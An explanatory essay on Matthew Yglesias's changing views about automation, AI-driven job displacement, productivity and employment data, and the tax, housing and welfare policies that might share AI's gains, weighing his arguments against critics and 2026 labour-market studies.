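# Matthew Yglesias on AI, jobs, economic growth and abundance

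## From too little automation to concern about job loss, 2015 to 2025

Matthew Yglesias is an American journalist who writes about economics and politics. He co-founded the news site Vox in 2014, left it in November 2020 to publish his own newsletter, Slow Boring, and co-hosts the podcast The Argument. In 2015 he thought the American economy suffered from too little automation, but in 2025 he urged his readers to take job losses from artificial intelligence (AI) seriously.

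Five economic terms run through his argument, and public debate often muddles them.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a new oven lets a baker make 50 loaves an hour instead of 40, the baker's labour productivity rises by a quarter. Aggregate demand is total spending in an economy, which fiscal policy (taxes and public spending) and monetary policy (chiefly interest rates) can raise or lower. When worried households stop eating out, restaurants lay off waiters even though no machine has replaced them. A tax rebate or lower interest rates can bring back the customers and the jobs.

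Displacement is the loss of particular jobs to a technology, whether or not the workers later find others. In *The automation myth* (2015), Yglesias recalled that desktop publishing software displaced graphic designers, including his mother, in the late 1980s. Many displaced workers find other work. Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018) gives the example of stable boys who became car mechanics. Lasting disemployment is a permanent fall in the share of people whose labour anyone will pay for. The stable boys would have suffered it if no employer had wanted them at a wage they could live on.

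The last term, the prime-age employment rate, is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. The Dangerous Economist (2025), an economics blog, explains why it is often a better guide than the unemployment rate, which can fall when discouraged people stop looking for work. An employment rate for everyone over 16 drops as the population ages and retires, a problem the 25-to-54 band reduces by leaving out most retirees. It also leaves out many students.

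### "The Automation Myth"

After the financial crisis of 2008, American hiring stayed weak for years, and many public figures blamed machines. President Obama pointed to cash machines and airport check-in kiosks. Senator Marco Rubio warned of "the fall of the worker", and the writer Barbara Ehrenreich thought even expensively educated people were no longer safe. Yglesias replied in Vox on 27 July 2015 that the problem was too little automation.

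He began with history, arguing that the fastest automation on record had displaced many workers without causing lasting job loss. Machines have replaced people for hundreds of years, and he granted that for the person replaced "it stinks". But output per American worker grew fastest between 1948 and 1973, when refrigerators replaced milkmen, automatic switches replaced telephone operators, and new fertilisers reduced the number of farm labourers. Over that period, by his figures, total employment rose by more than 50% and wages outpaced inflation by about 2.23 percentage points a year. The average worker's annual hours also fell by about 6%, from 1,909 in 1950 to 1,797 in 1973, which is equivalent to roughly three extra weeks of holiday.

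From this he drew a test. If robots were taking jobs in the 2010s, the workers who remained would be producing much more each. Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose 100 workers produce 1,000 units a week, ten apiece. In one case new machines let 90 workers produce the same 1,000 units, so ten people lose their jobs and output per worker rises by 11%. In the other case customers buy only 900 units and firms let ten people go. Ten people are out of work here too, but output per worker has not moved. (Yglesias switched between output per worker and output per hour. It matters little for these years, since hours per worker had stayed roughly flat.)

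The productivity numbers seemed to fit the second case. The Center for American Progress (2015), a left-leaning think tank, found that productivity grew 1.0% a year from June 2009 to June 2015, compared with an average of 2.2% from the end of 1948 to the end of 2007. CEPR (2015), another Washington think tank, had run the same test four months before Yglesias. It found growth below 1.0% a year over the previous four years, down from above 2.5% in the decade after 1995 and close to 3.0% from 1947 to 1973.

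Yglesias relied on a calculation by Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. It estimated that the typical household would have had about $30,000 more a year by 2013 if productivity had kept growing at its pre-1973 pace, or about $9,000 more if inequality had instead stayed at its 1973 level. He concluded that slow productivity growth was a bigger problem than inequality and was discussed much less.

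That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the $30,000 assumes that everyone's income rises in proportion, which recent history gave little reason to expect. VoxEU's *A brief history of middle-class economics*, a column on an economists' site unconnected with Vox, explains the Council's calculations. Labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.4% from 1973 to 1995, and by 2.3% from 1995 to 2013. Yet in that last period median household income rose by only 0.4% a year before taxes and transfers, even counting employer-paid health premiums. Productivity growth made higher middle-class incomes possible, but middle-class households missed out on most of the possible gain in those years. The test for robots still holds, because it depends only on the productivity growth rates.

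Yglesias attributed the weak hiring to insufficient aggregate demand, not automation. In the 2015 article, he argued briefly that weak sales left managers little money for new equipment and high unemployment gave them little reason to offer raises. On this account, the shortage of spending held back both jobs and automation. CEPR put the policy point more bluntly, saying workers had more to fear from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raising interest rates than from any robot.

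Slow productivity growth is evidence against a burst of automation, but it does not show that weak demand was the problem. Workers might instead have lacked the right skills or lived in the wrong places. The evidence for weak demand came later, with the recovery.

In the article, Yglesias worried mainly about a future without robots. An ageing country whose workers produce little more each year has to cut benefits for the old or raise taxes on the young, and he expected some of both. He was unimpressed by the start-ups of the day. Apps that sent a driver to collect dry cleaning or a takeaway meal did not make the cleaning or cooking more efficient. Smartphones had transformed media and entertainment, which fill many of people's waking hours but employ few workers, while food service, with around 9% of private-sector jobs, had barely changed. Faster automation would let the country afford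 benefits it was going without, such as earlier retirement, longer holidays and paid parental leave. He expected and welcomed "a world with less work", but wrote that "robots are never going to take all the jobs".

### What his critics objected to

The Federalist, a conservative online magazine, replied later that week with *5 Things Matt Yglesias Gets Wrong About Automation*. One of its objections, that productivity can lag far behind a new technology, applies directly to the test. Electricity reached American industry in the 1890s, but some twenty years passed before labour productivity began to climb, because firms first had to learn how best to use it. Low productivity growth in 2015 might therefore mean only that the computer's effects were still to come.

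This is a reasonable forecast, and as an account of the 2010s it supports Yglesias's argument. If firms had not yet learned to produce more with fewer people, new machines could not have been the reason they were hiring so few. But the lag counts against his judgement that smartphones and the internet "simply aren't economic game changers", because he assumed that a technology's first few decades are representative of its later effects.

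Productivity growth has picked up since. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate for the current business cycle to 2.2% a year, and its later release, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, covers the year to the third quarter of 2026. These rates are about the long-run average and well below the 1948–73 pace. The improvement could be due to a delayed payoff from digital technology or to stronger demand, which by Yglesias's reasoning gives managers the money and motive to buy equipment.

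The Federalist also pointed to workers whom a national average hides, citing the economist David Autor's view that automation hollows out middle-wage jobs and leaves high-paid and low-paid ones. This is a fair complaint against Yglesias's sweeping claim that robots caused none of the economy's recent problems, though he narrowed it in the same sentence to an "accelerating" pace of automation. A displaced clerk who takes a worse-paid job delivering meals has been harmed. But the clerk is still employed, so hollowing out explains low wages better than it explains a lack of jobs. Autor's work also gives little support to fears of lasting job loss. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), he argued that computers take over routine tasks while making human problem-solving, adaptability and creativity more valuable. Economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on low-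 and middle-wage workers, similarly concluded that automation had eliminated jobs in particular occupations but that there was no basis for blaming it for overall joblessness.

The reply's strongest point was about distribution. Yglesias had assumed that the proceeds of automation would pay for leisure and public services, and The Federalist asked why the people who owned the machines would agree to that. His only answer in 2015 was the condition "given decent public policy".

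The economist Brad DeLong, a friendlier critic, agreed with the substance of the article but objected to its headline and teaser. In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015), he complained that they promised something the article did not deliver. He suggested saying instead that the robots were not taking jobs, "at least, not yet", and that the thing to worry about was that they were not making workers more productive. This was a weaker claim than Yglesias's, which was that even if automation did speed up, there was "no real reason to believe that it will be a problem". Yglesias's evidence about slow productivity growth supported DeLong's version, but his only support for the stronger claim was the precedent of 1948 to 1973.

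### The recovery, and a change of position

Yglesias returned to the subject in *It's time to take AI job loss seriously*, published on Slow Boring on 12 March 2025. He opened by using the prime-age employment rate to check whether he had been right ten years earlier. The table gives his figures and adds three others. The pandemic low is from The Dangerous Economist, and the latest reading available when he wrote is from *Employment-Population Ratio* (2025) in FRED, a Federal Reserve database. The third, a recent reading, is from *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* by the economist Guy Berger (2026).

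| Date | Prime-age employment rate | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2000 | nearly 82% | end of the dot-com boom |
| Autumn 2003 | about 78.6% | low point after the bust |
| Spring 2007 | 80.2% | before the financial crisis |
| Winter 2009–10 | just below 75% | low point after the crisis |
| Four years later | 77.1% | the slow recovery |
| January 2020 | 80.6% | before Covid |
| April 2020 | 69.6% | Covid shutdowns |
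| June 2023 | 80.9% | after the rebound |
| February 2025 | 80.5% | latest figure when he wrote |
| November 2026 | 80.7% | latest figure |

The employment rate rose more than five and a half points from its 2010 level and passed its 2007 peak, while the cash machines and check-in kiosks stayed in place. If machines had permanently eliminated the need for several workers in every hundred, the rate should have stayed near its 2010 level. The recovery is strong evidence that automation did not permanently eliminate the jobs missing in the 2010s. They were missing for a reason that time or policy could fix.

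Yglesias attributes the difference to policy. He says officials in the Obama years feared inflation and settled for a slow recovery, while those in 2020 chose differently and got a faster one. The employment rate took about ten years to rise from below 75% to 80.6% after the first slump, and a little over three years to rise from 69.6% to 80.9% after the second. But many people who lost work in April 2020 had jobs to return to once the shutdowns ended, which was much less true of builders and bank staff in 2009, so some of the faster rebound would probably have happened under more timid policy. The figures fit the demand theory well, but they are stronger evidence against the robot theory than for the demand theory.

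The rate also counts a person in a worse job the same as a person in a good one. It has never regained its spring 2000 level, and a small lasting loss of employment, from automation or anything else, could explain part of that gap of about one percentage point.

None of this can settle what AI will do. The people displaced by kiosks could move to work that kiosks couldn't do, and the recovery shows that there was enough of it. AI may learn the next job as well as the last one, and employment data from before it arrived can't show whether it will. Extra spending, the cure that worked last time, also depends on what the technology can do. It creates jobs when firms need people to fill the extra orders, as a busy restaurant needs waiters. But a firm whose software can draft another thousand contracts at almost no cost may take on the clients and hire nobody. The extra spending would then create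 jobs only if the money went to other human work. Even the steady reading of November 2026 shows only what employers have done so far, and it would look the same shortly before a large displacement as it would if none were coming.

Yglesias seems to have seen his record as a credential rather than a forecast. He called the history "throat-clearing", meant to establish his bona fides, and then wrote that it was time "to think seriously about AI-induced job displacement". The subtitle added that big change was coming and that policy needed to adjust.

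He retracted nothing he had said about the 2010s and repeated his view that productivity growth is fundamentally good, but he dropped the assurance that faster automation would be no problem. He later also lost confidence that people's liking for human contact would protect jobs. Mother Jones' *Our Automated Future* (2011) quotes him on a boat tour in San Antonio, where a recording could have replaced the guide but had not, because the guide was funny and warm and "people like other people". By July 2026, he was arguing that AI might displace most white-collar workers, and in Slow Boring's *Will AI take your job?* he called such faith in the human touch "too rosy". He had not gone that far in public in March 2025, when he used the word "displacement", which leaves room for displaced workers to find other work.

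## Will AI replace most workers?

Yglesias defended his stronger claim on 23 July 2026 in *Why AI might not replace us after all*, an episode of The Argument. He spoke with his co-host, the journalist Jerusalem Demsas, and their guest Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. According to the episode page, Yglesias "thinks a white-collar wipeout is coming", while Demsas and Lee think people have enough time to adapt.

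In his written summary for Slow Boring, Yglesias described opinion about AI and jobs as a horseshoe. At one end, ordinary people worry about their work. At the other, the leading figures in the AI industry expect massive disruption soon and the total displacement of human workers in the longer term. Economists and journalists are in between. Economists know that people have wrongly predicted permanent job loss for centuries, and journalists suspect AI companies of talking up their products. Yglesias sides with the two ends. He called the economists' view "a misguided midwit take" that gives too much weight to 250 years of industrial history. His position was less firm in May 2025, when he wrote that AI might stall, run out of control, or bring a "normal" economic transformation.

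His warning about history is fair, since someone in 1750 who generalised from the previous thousand years would not have foreseen the Industrial Revolution. AI would break with the industrial precedent if it could also do the work that displaced people move to. Economists have worried about this before. In The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), the economist Alex Imas, who finds mass job loss implausible, traced the best argument for it to David Ricardo. Ricardo at first welcomed machinery but later had doubts. Still, distrusting the precedent doesn't give us a reason to think AI will be the exception. Yglesias himself had relied on the precedent in "The Automation Myth".

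AI insiders are better placed to predict what the next models will do, though they also profit when those models seem powerful. They know less about how quickly a hospital or an insurer will reorganise around a model. Yglesias made a similar complaint in his May 2025 Slow Boring post *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, where he wrote that people in tech often don't understand economics or American public policy very well. Employers' statements are even weaker evidence. The Washington think tank Brookings points out that a chief executive would rather blame AI for layoffs than admit to hiring too many people after the pandemic.

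### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Demsas and Lee object that most jobs consist of several tasks, and automating some of them leaves the others. An estate agent writes listings, values houses, shows buyers round and calms nervous sellers. If software writes the listings, the agent can spend more time with the sellers.

The episode also covered a more precise version of this argument, the O-ring theory, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his model, the qualities of the tasks multiply together, so doing one task badly lowers the value of all the rest.

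An example with invented numbers, not taken from Kremer or the podcast, shows what this means for a worker. Suppose a product takes ten tasks and people do each at a quality of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Output is the ten qualities multiplied together, or about 0.35. Perfecting the tenth task would raise it to about 0.39, a gain of 0.04. If machines take over the other nine tasks and do them at 0.99, output rises to about 0.82, and perfecting the tenth task would add another 0.09. The same improvement in the remaining worker's task now adds more than twice as much output, so the firm has good reason to pay for someone skilled.

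That advantage lasts until a machine can also do the tenth task. With machines doing all ten tasks at 0.99, output is about 0.90, and putting the person back on the tenth would cut it to 0.82. The worker in this example is most valuable just before a machine takes over the last task, so rising pay in a partly automated job doesn't guarantee that the job will last.

Making workers more valuable doesn't necessarily create more jobs either. Each team in the example now produces more than twice as much, so a firm that sells the same amount needs fewer than half as many teams. Employment falls unless customers buy much more as the product gets cheaper or better.

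Yglesias's posts about journalism, his own trade, describe work that people do want more of. In *Journalists should use A.I. more*, Yglesias (2026) wrote about good reporters who struggle with writing. News organisations used to give them extra editing or pair them with a writer, but they have lost the revenue that paid for this, and some promising reporting no longer gets done. He thought such reporters could give their notes and interviews to a language model and get story ideas back. The need is greatest in everyday coverage of state and local government. Using AI this way takes little work from editors, because newsrooms could no longer afford the extra editing anyway.

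His account of his own newsletter is less reassuring. In *Cyborg Slow Boring*, Yglesias (2025) said that language models now do the literature reviews he once had a person do. He finds the results better in some ways and worse in some important ones, but much faster and cheaper to get. The main benefit for him is that he can order many more reviews with less planning. Demand for reviews grew, as optimists about automation would hope, but the models did the extra work. Yglesias himself does the remaining human work, deciding what to look into and what to make of the findings.

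### How fast employers will change

The episode's chapter list gives Lee's answer as "it's all about timescales". He and Demsas expect AI to displace jobs, but about as gradually as work normally changes. Lee had made a related argument in *Why Artificial Intelligence Won't Cause Mass Unemployment*, an episode of the podcast The Realignment. He said software had made limited headway in the physical world during the 2010s, and he expected AI to follow a similar path. Yglesias thinks this underrates the pace of technological change. In December 2025 he wrote that most people did not appreciate how powerful the best models were "or how rapidly they are improving".

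AI models can improve quickly while employers change slowly. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reviews surveys of firms and workers. About 20% of firms use AI, according to the Census Bureau, while over 40% of people with jobs said in a household survey that they used it at work. Four in five executives in a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey said their AI investments had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. Personal computers, like electricity before them, took years to raise productivity. Firms bought them in large numbers in the 1980s, but the measurable gains came only in the late 1990s.

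Bank tellers are a standard example in arguments about how quickly automation replaces workers, and both sides can use them. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) describes data that the economist James Bessen collected. The United States had about 100,000 cash machines by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015, yet the number of tellers rose. Bessen attributed the increase to banks opening more branches because the machines made branches cheaper to run. Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that there were more tellers today than when the cash machine was created.

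In the May 2025 post, Yglesias replied that the number of tellers had peaked in 2007 and had since fallen by about 50%. Official data roughly support his figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* lists 607,960 tellers, and the bureau counted 340,820 in May 2023, a fall of 44%. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* attributes the decline to digital banking, mobile apps and automation. The cash machine had taken over one of the tellers' tasks, and the later technologies took over much of the rest.

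Yglesias concluded that the old forecasts had been wrong mainly about timing. But the timing supports Lee, because even after the decline began, the number of tellers shrank by only about 3.5% a year, slowly enough for banks to manage much of it without layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a further 13% fall between 2025 and 2035, but still expects about 26,800 openings a year as tellers retire or change occupation. In a decline this slow, many of those who lose out are people banks would otherwise have hired.

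Truck drivers may be replaced sooner. Vance had suggested that AI would let them sleep more and spend more of their day on the last mile of delivery. Yglesias thought this made no sense, because driverless taxis were already operating in several American cities and he saw no particular technical obstacle to automating the last mile too. He wrote that the point of a self-driving truck is to eliminate the driver's job, and that "lying to people won't help". Someone would still have to unload the freight, but warehouse staff at either end could do that.

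Governments could also slow automation on purpose. One chapter of the episode dealt with protectionism, using petrol pumps and self-driving trucks as examples. New Jersey has long barred motorists from filling their own tanks, which has kept pump attendants employed there for decades after most of the country switched to self-service. A similar rule could keep drivers in self-driving trucks at customers' expense.

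### The human touch

Demsas and Lee also think people will often pay extra to deal with a human. Yglesias replied that "lots of people are mediocre and half of them are below average". He wrote that a robot by definition can't replace the footballers Lionel Messi or Lamine Yamal, but that the vast majority of people are not stars at anything, and few work in jobs where the rules forbid automation.

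Chess, another of the episode's examples, fits his argument well. Computers have been able to beat the world champion since the 1990s. Audiences still follow human players, but their interest supports only a few professionals. In May 2025 he had expected something similar in other fields. People might keep paying for live sport and music, and the rewards for excelling at an obscure sport such as water polo might "explode", but very few workers would benefit.

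His reply is weaker where customers want company more than excellence. A parent choosing a nursery or a widower in a care home may prefer an ordinary human carer to an excellent machine, and average workers can do that kind of work. How many jobs this protects depends on how much extra people will pay for a human as the automated alternative gets cheaper, and Yglesias's summary doesn't include an estimate. The preference for human company does little to protect the white-collar jobs he is most worried about, because many of them involve no contact with customers. For example, few people would pay more for electricity to have a person reconcile the supplier's invoices.

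### The job market in 2026

If AI were wiping out white-collar jobs, unemployment should be rising faster in the occupations most exposed to it. SIEPR checked this with the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could affect, then compared unemployment rates in 2022 and 2026. Unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed, so the job market seems to have weakened for everyone.

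But the comparison leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because the survey classifies unemployed people by the occupation of their last job. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

Payroll records give a better view of young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. This is the August revision, which extends the data in the version discussed on the podcast. Across all ages, the paper found no sign of widespread displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

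Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% gap in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The details suggest that AI contributed to the shortfall. It came mainly from reduced hiring, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use AI to help them work, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. The study's suggested explanation is that AI is good at what textbooks teach and worse at what people learn on the job. This is close to the O-ring argument's prediction, with experienced staff doing the tasks that machines can't yet do. But if firms stop hiring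 beginners, it is unclear how anyone will gain that experience.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. Two other studies found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT's release. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for such influences, the decline among beginners became notable only in 2024, according to SIEPR. By then the models were much better and many more firms were using them. Higher interest rates could plausibly explain the early part of the decline, but they don't explain well why the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

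*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report that looked beyond young workers. The report came from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. It found that the country would have had about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if the 2005–19 trend had continued. The actual number was about 31.9 million, a gap of 1.5 million. The researchers attributed the gap to workers never being hired, rather than to layoffs.

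The size of that gap depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. The drop in actual jobs is smaller, about 700,000 since April 2023, or roughly 2%. It also began only five months after ChatGPT's release, which is very early for AI to have been the main cause. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors. Over the same period, the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, and the prime-age employment rate has stayed close to its pre-pandemic level. So far, the figures are consistent with some displacement from office work but show no lasting drop in overall employment, which is closer to what Demsas and Lee expect than to mass job loss.

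They are a much weaker test of what Yglesias expects later. His public summary gives no date, so no single year's figures could prove him wrong. Brookings adds that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in employment data, and that even a sound finding about today's models could soon be out of date.

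## Who would share in the abundance?

If AI displaces workers on the scale Yglesias expects, the country will produce more with less labour, and he thinks this could leave nearly everyone better off. In 2015 he asked only for "decent public policy", but ten years later he began to say what that policy would have to do. His May 2025 Slow Boring post covered taxes, housing and transport in the United States. *We may miss the sweatshops*, which he wrote for The Argument in early 2026, was mainly about poor countries, whose prospects worried him more.

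### The tax base

Automation ought to make a welfare state easier to afford, because when machines do more of the work, a country gives up less by supporting people who are retired, ill or at home with a baby. As he had in 2015, Yglesias hoped that automation would pay for better benefits, including generous Social Security (the federal pension) and Medicare (health insurance, mainly for people over 65). But payroll taxes on wages fund Social Security and much of Medicare. If wages shrink relative to the economy, both programmes could run short of money while the country gets richer, which he called "a dumb, avoidable problem".

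As an invented example, suppose output rises from 100 to 130 while payroll falls from 40 to 35. A payroll tax of 12.4%, the Social Security rate that employers and employees split, would then raise 4.34 instead of 4.96, an eighth less, even though the economy had grown by 30%. But all other income would have risen from 60 to 95, and a tax of about 0.65% on it would make up the difference. For pensions to grow as fast as output, Social Security would need 6.45, and the tax on other income would have to be about 2.2%. The country could easily afford either tax, but Congress would have to pass it.

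*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) looks at the whole federal budget. It starts from official projections in which federal debt climbs from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% thirty years later. In its harshest scenario, AI raises annual productivity growth by one percentage point, unemployment ends up two points higher, the share of adults in the labour force ends up four points lower, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Debt still ends up 49 percentage points below the projection.

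It would end up 94 points below if the same people received the extra income as a mixture of wages and profits. The difference arises because the federal government taxes capital more lightly. Dynan and colleagues assumed that it would collect about 15% of the extra capital income, compared with 25.9% of the mixture. So Yglesias is right that a shift away from wages erodes the tax base, but in this scenario growth more than makes up for it. But the scenario is mild compared with the wipeout of white-collar jobs he has in mind, and a much larger fall in wages could change the result.

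The improvement also depends on holding benefits down. In the mildest scenario, where everyone's income rises in proportion, debt falls by 39 points relative to the projection, and 30 of those points come from public spending growing more slowly than GDP. For example, people already drawing Social Security get increases tied to prices, so they would fall behind workers whose wages were rising faster. Yglesias wants to use the proceeds of automation for more generous benefits. The more Congress did that, the less the budget would improve.

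*How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that workers' total income is the size of the economy multiplied by their share of it, so faster growth can offset a smaller share. Suppose that without AI the economy would grow by 2% a year per person and workers would receive 60% of total income. If AI raised growth to 5%, workers as a group would earn as much after ten years as they would have without AI, even if their share fell to about 45%. With 10% growth, their share could fall to 28%. In the post's most extreme case, the share drops to 22.9%, and a transfer of 5.3% of GDP would make up the loss.

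Federal payroll taxes come to about 6% of GDP, so the post suggests compensating workers partly by replacing those taxes with a consumption tax, which would also apply to shareholders' spending. This would help a nurse who still has a salary, but an accountant who has lost theirs would gain nothing from the payroll tax cut and would still pay the consumption tax, so they would need a direct payment. The sums don't include an estimate of how many people would be in that position. Compensation would be harder if AI cut labour's share sharply but added little to growth, because there would be little extra output to fund the transfers.

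### Servants, cars and houses

Displaced workers would also need to be able to afford the things they want. Yglesias illustrated the problem with the crime writer Agatha Christie, who recalled in her memoir that in her youth she couldn't imagine being too poor for servants or rich enough for a car. Over her lifetime, factory workers became far more productive, so factories could pay higher wages. A maid could clean no more rooms a day than before, but her employer had to match what she could earn elsewhere. Cars became cheap relative to wages, while servants became a luxury. This is the Baumol effect, in which work whose productivity doesn't grow becomes relatively more expensive as productivity and wages rise elsewhere.

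Yglesias used the same idea against conservatives who are nostalgic for the 1950s and take the number of mothers at home in those years as a sign of wealth. He thought it showed that families were poorer, and that a wife who stayed at home therefore gave up less in wages.

He feared that AI would repeat the pattern, with housing rather than servants becoming harder to afford. He expected AI to take over white-collar work first, leaving construction, where productivity has generally been falling since the 1960s, with "explosive cost growth". AI also wouldn't remove the planning rules that limit building where people most want to live. Christie's contemporaries lost their maids but gained cars and washing machines, and many people remember the period fondly, but Yglesias found a future with endless digital entertainment and too few homes "less appealing".

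His forecast about building costs doesn't fit well with his forecast about office jobs. The Baumol effect pushes up builders' pay because builders could earn more doing something else. If AI wipes out office jobs, that alternative gets worse, and former office workers start looking for building work. Yglesias himself wrote in The Argument that white-collar job losses would produce "a huge new group of potential workers for manual labor jobs". In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (September 2026), he criticised partial equilibrium thinking, which changes one part of the economy and holds everything else fixed. He was writing about data centres, but the criticism also applies to his construction forecast, which changes office work but holds the supply of builders fixed.

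Costs could still rise for a while, since a laid-off paralegal would need training to wire a house. They could rise for longer if AI made most office workers more productive and better paid instead of replacing them. But builders' wages are unlikely to soar while many people who have lost office jobs need work.

The fear about planning rules is sounder because it doesn't depend on what builders earn. If a city allows no more homes, people who have grown rich from AI will bid up the price of the existing ones, even if construction gets cheaper. Landlords would then collect part of any cash payment to displaced workers through higher rents.

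Looser housing rules are therefore his most important remedy. He also proposed congestion pricing, a charge for driving on busy roads, because driverless cars make long journeys more bearable, so people may travel more and make traffic worse. These cars could also free much of the space cities use for parking, but only if local parking rules allow it. To deal with AI's demand for electricity, he wanted to tax pollution and use the revenue to cut taxes on useful activity. He rejected both the Trump administration's neglect of air pollution and attempts to block data centres to meet climate targets.

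Yglesias admitted that he had favoured these policies for ten or fifteen years and that they "aren't good enough or creative enough". He asked what tax system would work if human labour lost much of its value, but did not answer. The taxes he favours are a poor solution, because a congestion charge or a pollution tax works by reducing the thing it taxes, so neither can replace payroll taxes for long. They are also hard to enact, as he noted when discussing New York's long fight over a limited congestion charge.

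Others have proposed taxing or sharing the income that would be growing. Dynan and colleagues discuss higher taxes on capital, taxes on consumption, and public ownership of company shares. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a state investment fund, which Fortune (2026) describes as part of a plan to give Americans half of the biggest AI companies. Higher capital taxes would raise a lot of money if profits surged, but they discourage investment, and capital can move abroad. Spending plans have limits too. Paying everyone $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and debt interest.

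### Would voters insist on a share?

Yglesias worries about whether the United States will choose well, but he thinks the sensible choices are fairly clear. Rich democracies already know how to tax and run a safety net. If machines produce more and the economy needs less human labour, the usual objections to a bigger safety net, that it is unaffordable and would discourage work, become weaker. He argues that as long as American democracy survives, competition for votes gives politicians "strong incentives" to spread the gains.

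In *AI could destroy the labor market* (2026), Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer and columnist at The Argument, made a similar case with more confidence, writing that "the most boring, well-established social democratic policy approaches will work perfectly fine". He allowed that AI's direct effects, such as cheating in schools or companions that displace friends, might each need a separate solution, but thought its effect on incomes did not. Jacobin's *The Solution to AI-Driven Job Displacement Is a Robust Welfare State* (2023) had argued similarly and warned that moving workers between jobs can be a disaster in a country without such a welfare state.

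Bruenig's argument is about what would work, but voters seem to want something else. In the poll he was responding to, by the Democratic research firm Blue Rose, 54% of Americans wanted the government to address AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17% preferred direct income support. Dynan and colleagues cite another survey, of 12,000 Americans, in which 67% said a future where robots left most people without traditional jobs would be mostly bad. Asked how to provide incomes in such a future, 39% chose a public job programme and 31% a universal payment.

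Yglesias thinks attitudes will have to change. In a December 2025 post that Dynan and colleagues quote, he recommended the outlook of the old English gentleman, who did no paid work but was "not just a layabout" and led a life others considered respectable.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts in *AI & Jobs* that support for people without work would last. He argues that workers have leverage because they can strike, and that they would lose it if nobody needed their labour. Their spending would not give them leverage either, because a government that stopped their benefits could leave the money with taxpayers, who would spend it instead.

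Leicht thinks habits and institutions would sustain the welfare state for some years. But he also thinks people accept redistribution partly because most of them work, face similar risks and can imagine losing a job themselves. A small class of owners who had never shared those risks might come to see everyone else as freeloaders. Benefits would then shrink gradually, and the people who lost them would have no way to force anyone to restore them. He cites the recent cuts to American foreign aid as evidence that even small sums are at risk when the recipients have no leverage.

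Pensioners are a better comparison than recipients of foreign aid, who can't vote in American elections. Most pensioners do no paid work and couldn't win anything by striking, yet Social Security has survived for generations, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But Dynan and colleagues attribute much of the programme's political protection to the belief that retirees earned their benefits by working and paying in. They warn that cutting payroll taxes heavily and filling the gap with general revenue would undermine that belief. That change is the simplest way to repair the tax base, but it could weaken the support Yglesias is counting on. Young people who never found a first job also wouldn't have paid anything in.

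Elections have also led to both more and less redistribution. Congress expanded public health insurance for poor families and subsidised private cover for others, but it passed large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025, and large benefit cuts in 2025.

Yglesias thinks politicians would have to respond to mass job losses, and Free Systems' May 2026 essay, *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, gives some support for this. It predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI. It cites estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so a two-point rise could decide a close election. But the essay also argues that Americans won their major social programmes through conflict, as when strikes and populist movements pushed Franklin Roosevelt towards the New Deal. Roosevelt's opponents had just lost much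 of their wealth in the Depression, whereas the owners of AI companies would be richer than ever. Dynan and colleagues similarly warn that if a government waits for proof that income has shifted from workers to owners of capital, the people who gained may block some policies.

### Countries with no vote

People in poor countries can't vote for a share of American profits, and Yglesias sees little precedent for large, lasting transfers to them. So far, poor countries have escaped poverty mainly by selling things to richer ones, and he fears AI will end this.

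Yglesias begins his argument with the clothing industry. Britain's industrial revolution centred on textiles, and almost every country that later industrialised successfully started with them too. Making clothes takes simple machines and many workers, and even a badly paid factory job can beat subsistence farming. Countries then move on to more complicated goods. Each newcomer has been able to borrow money and knowledge from those ahead, so Korea caught up faster than Japan, and China faster than Korea. But foreign customers buy from a newcomer because its labour is cheap. A robot that made socks for less would take the whole market, since nobody buys socks to feel connected to the person who made them.

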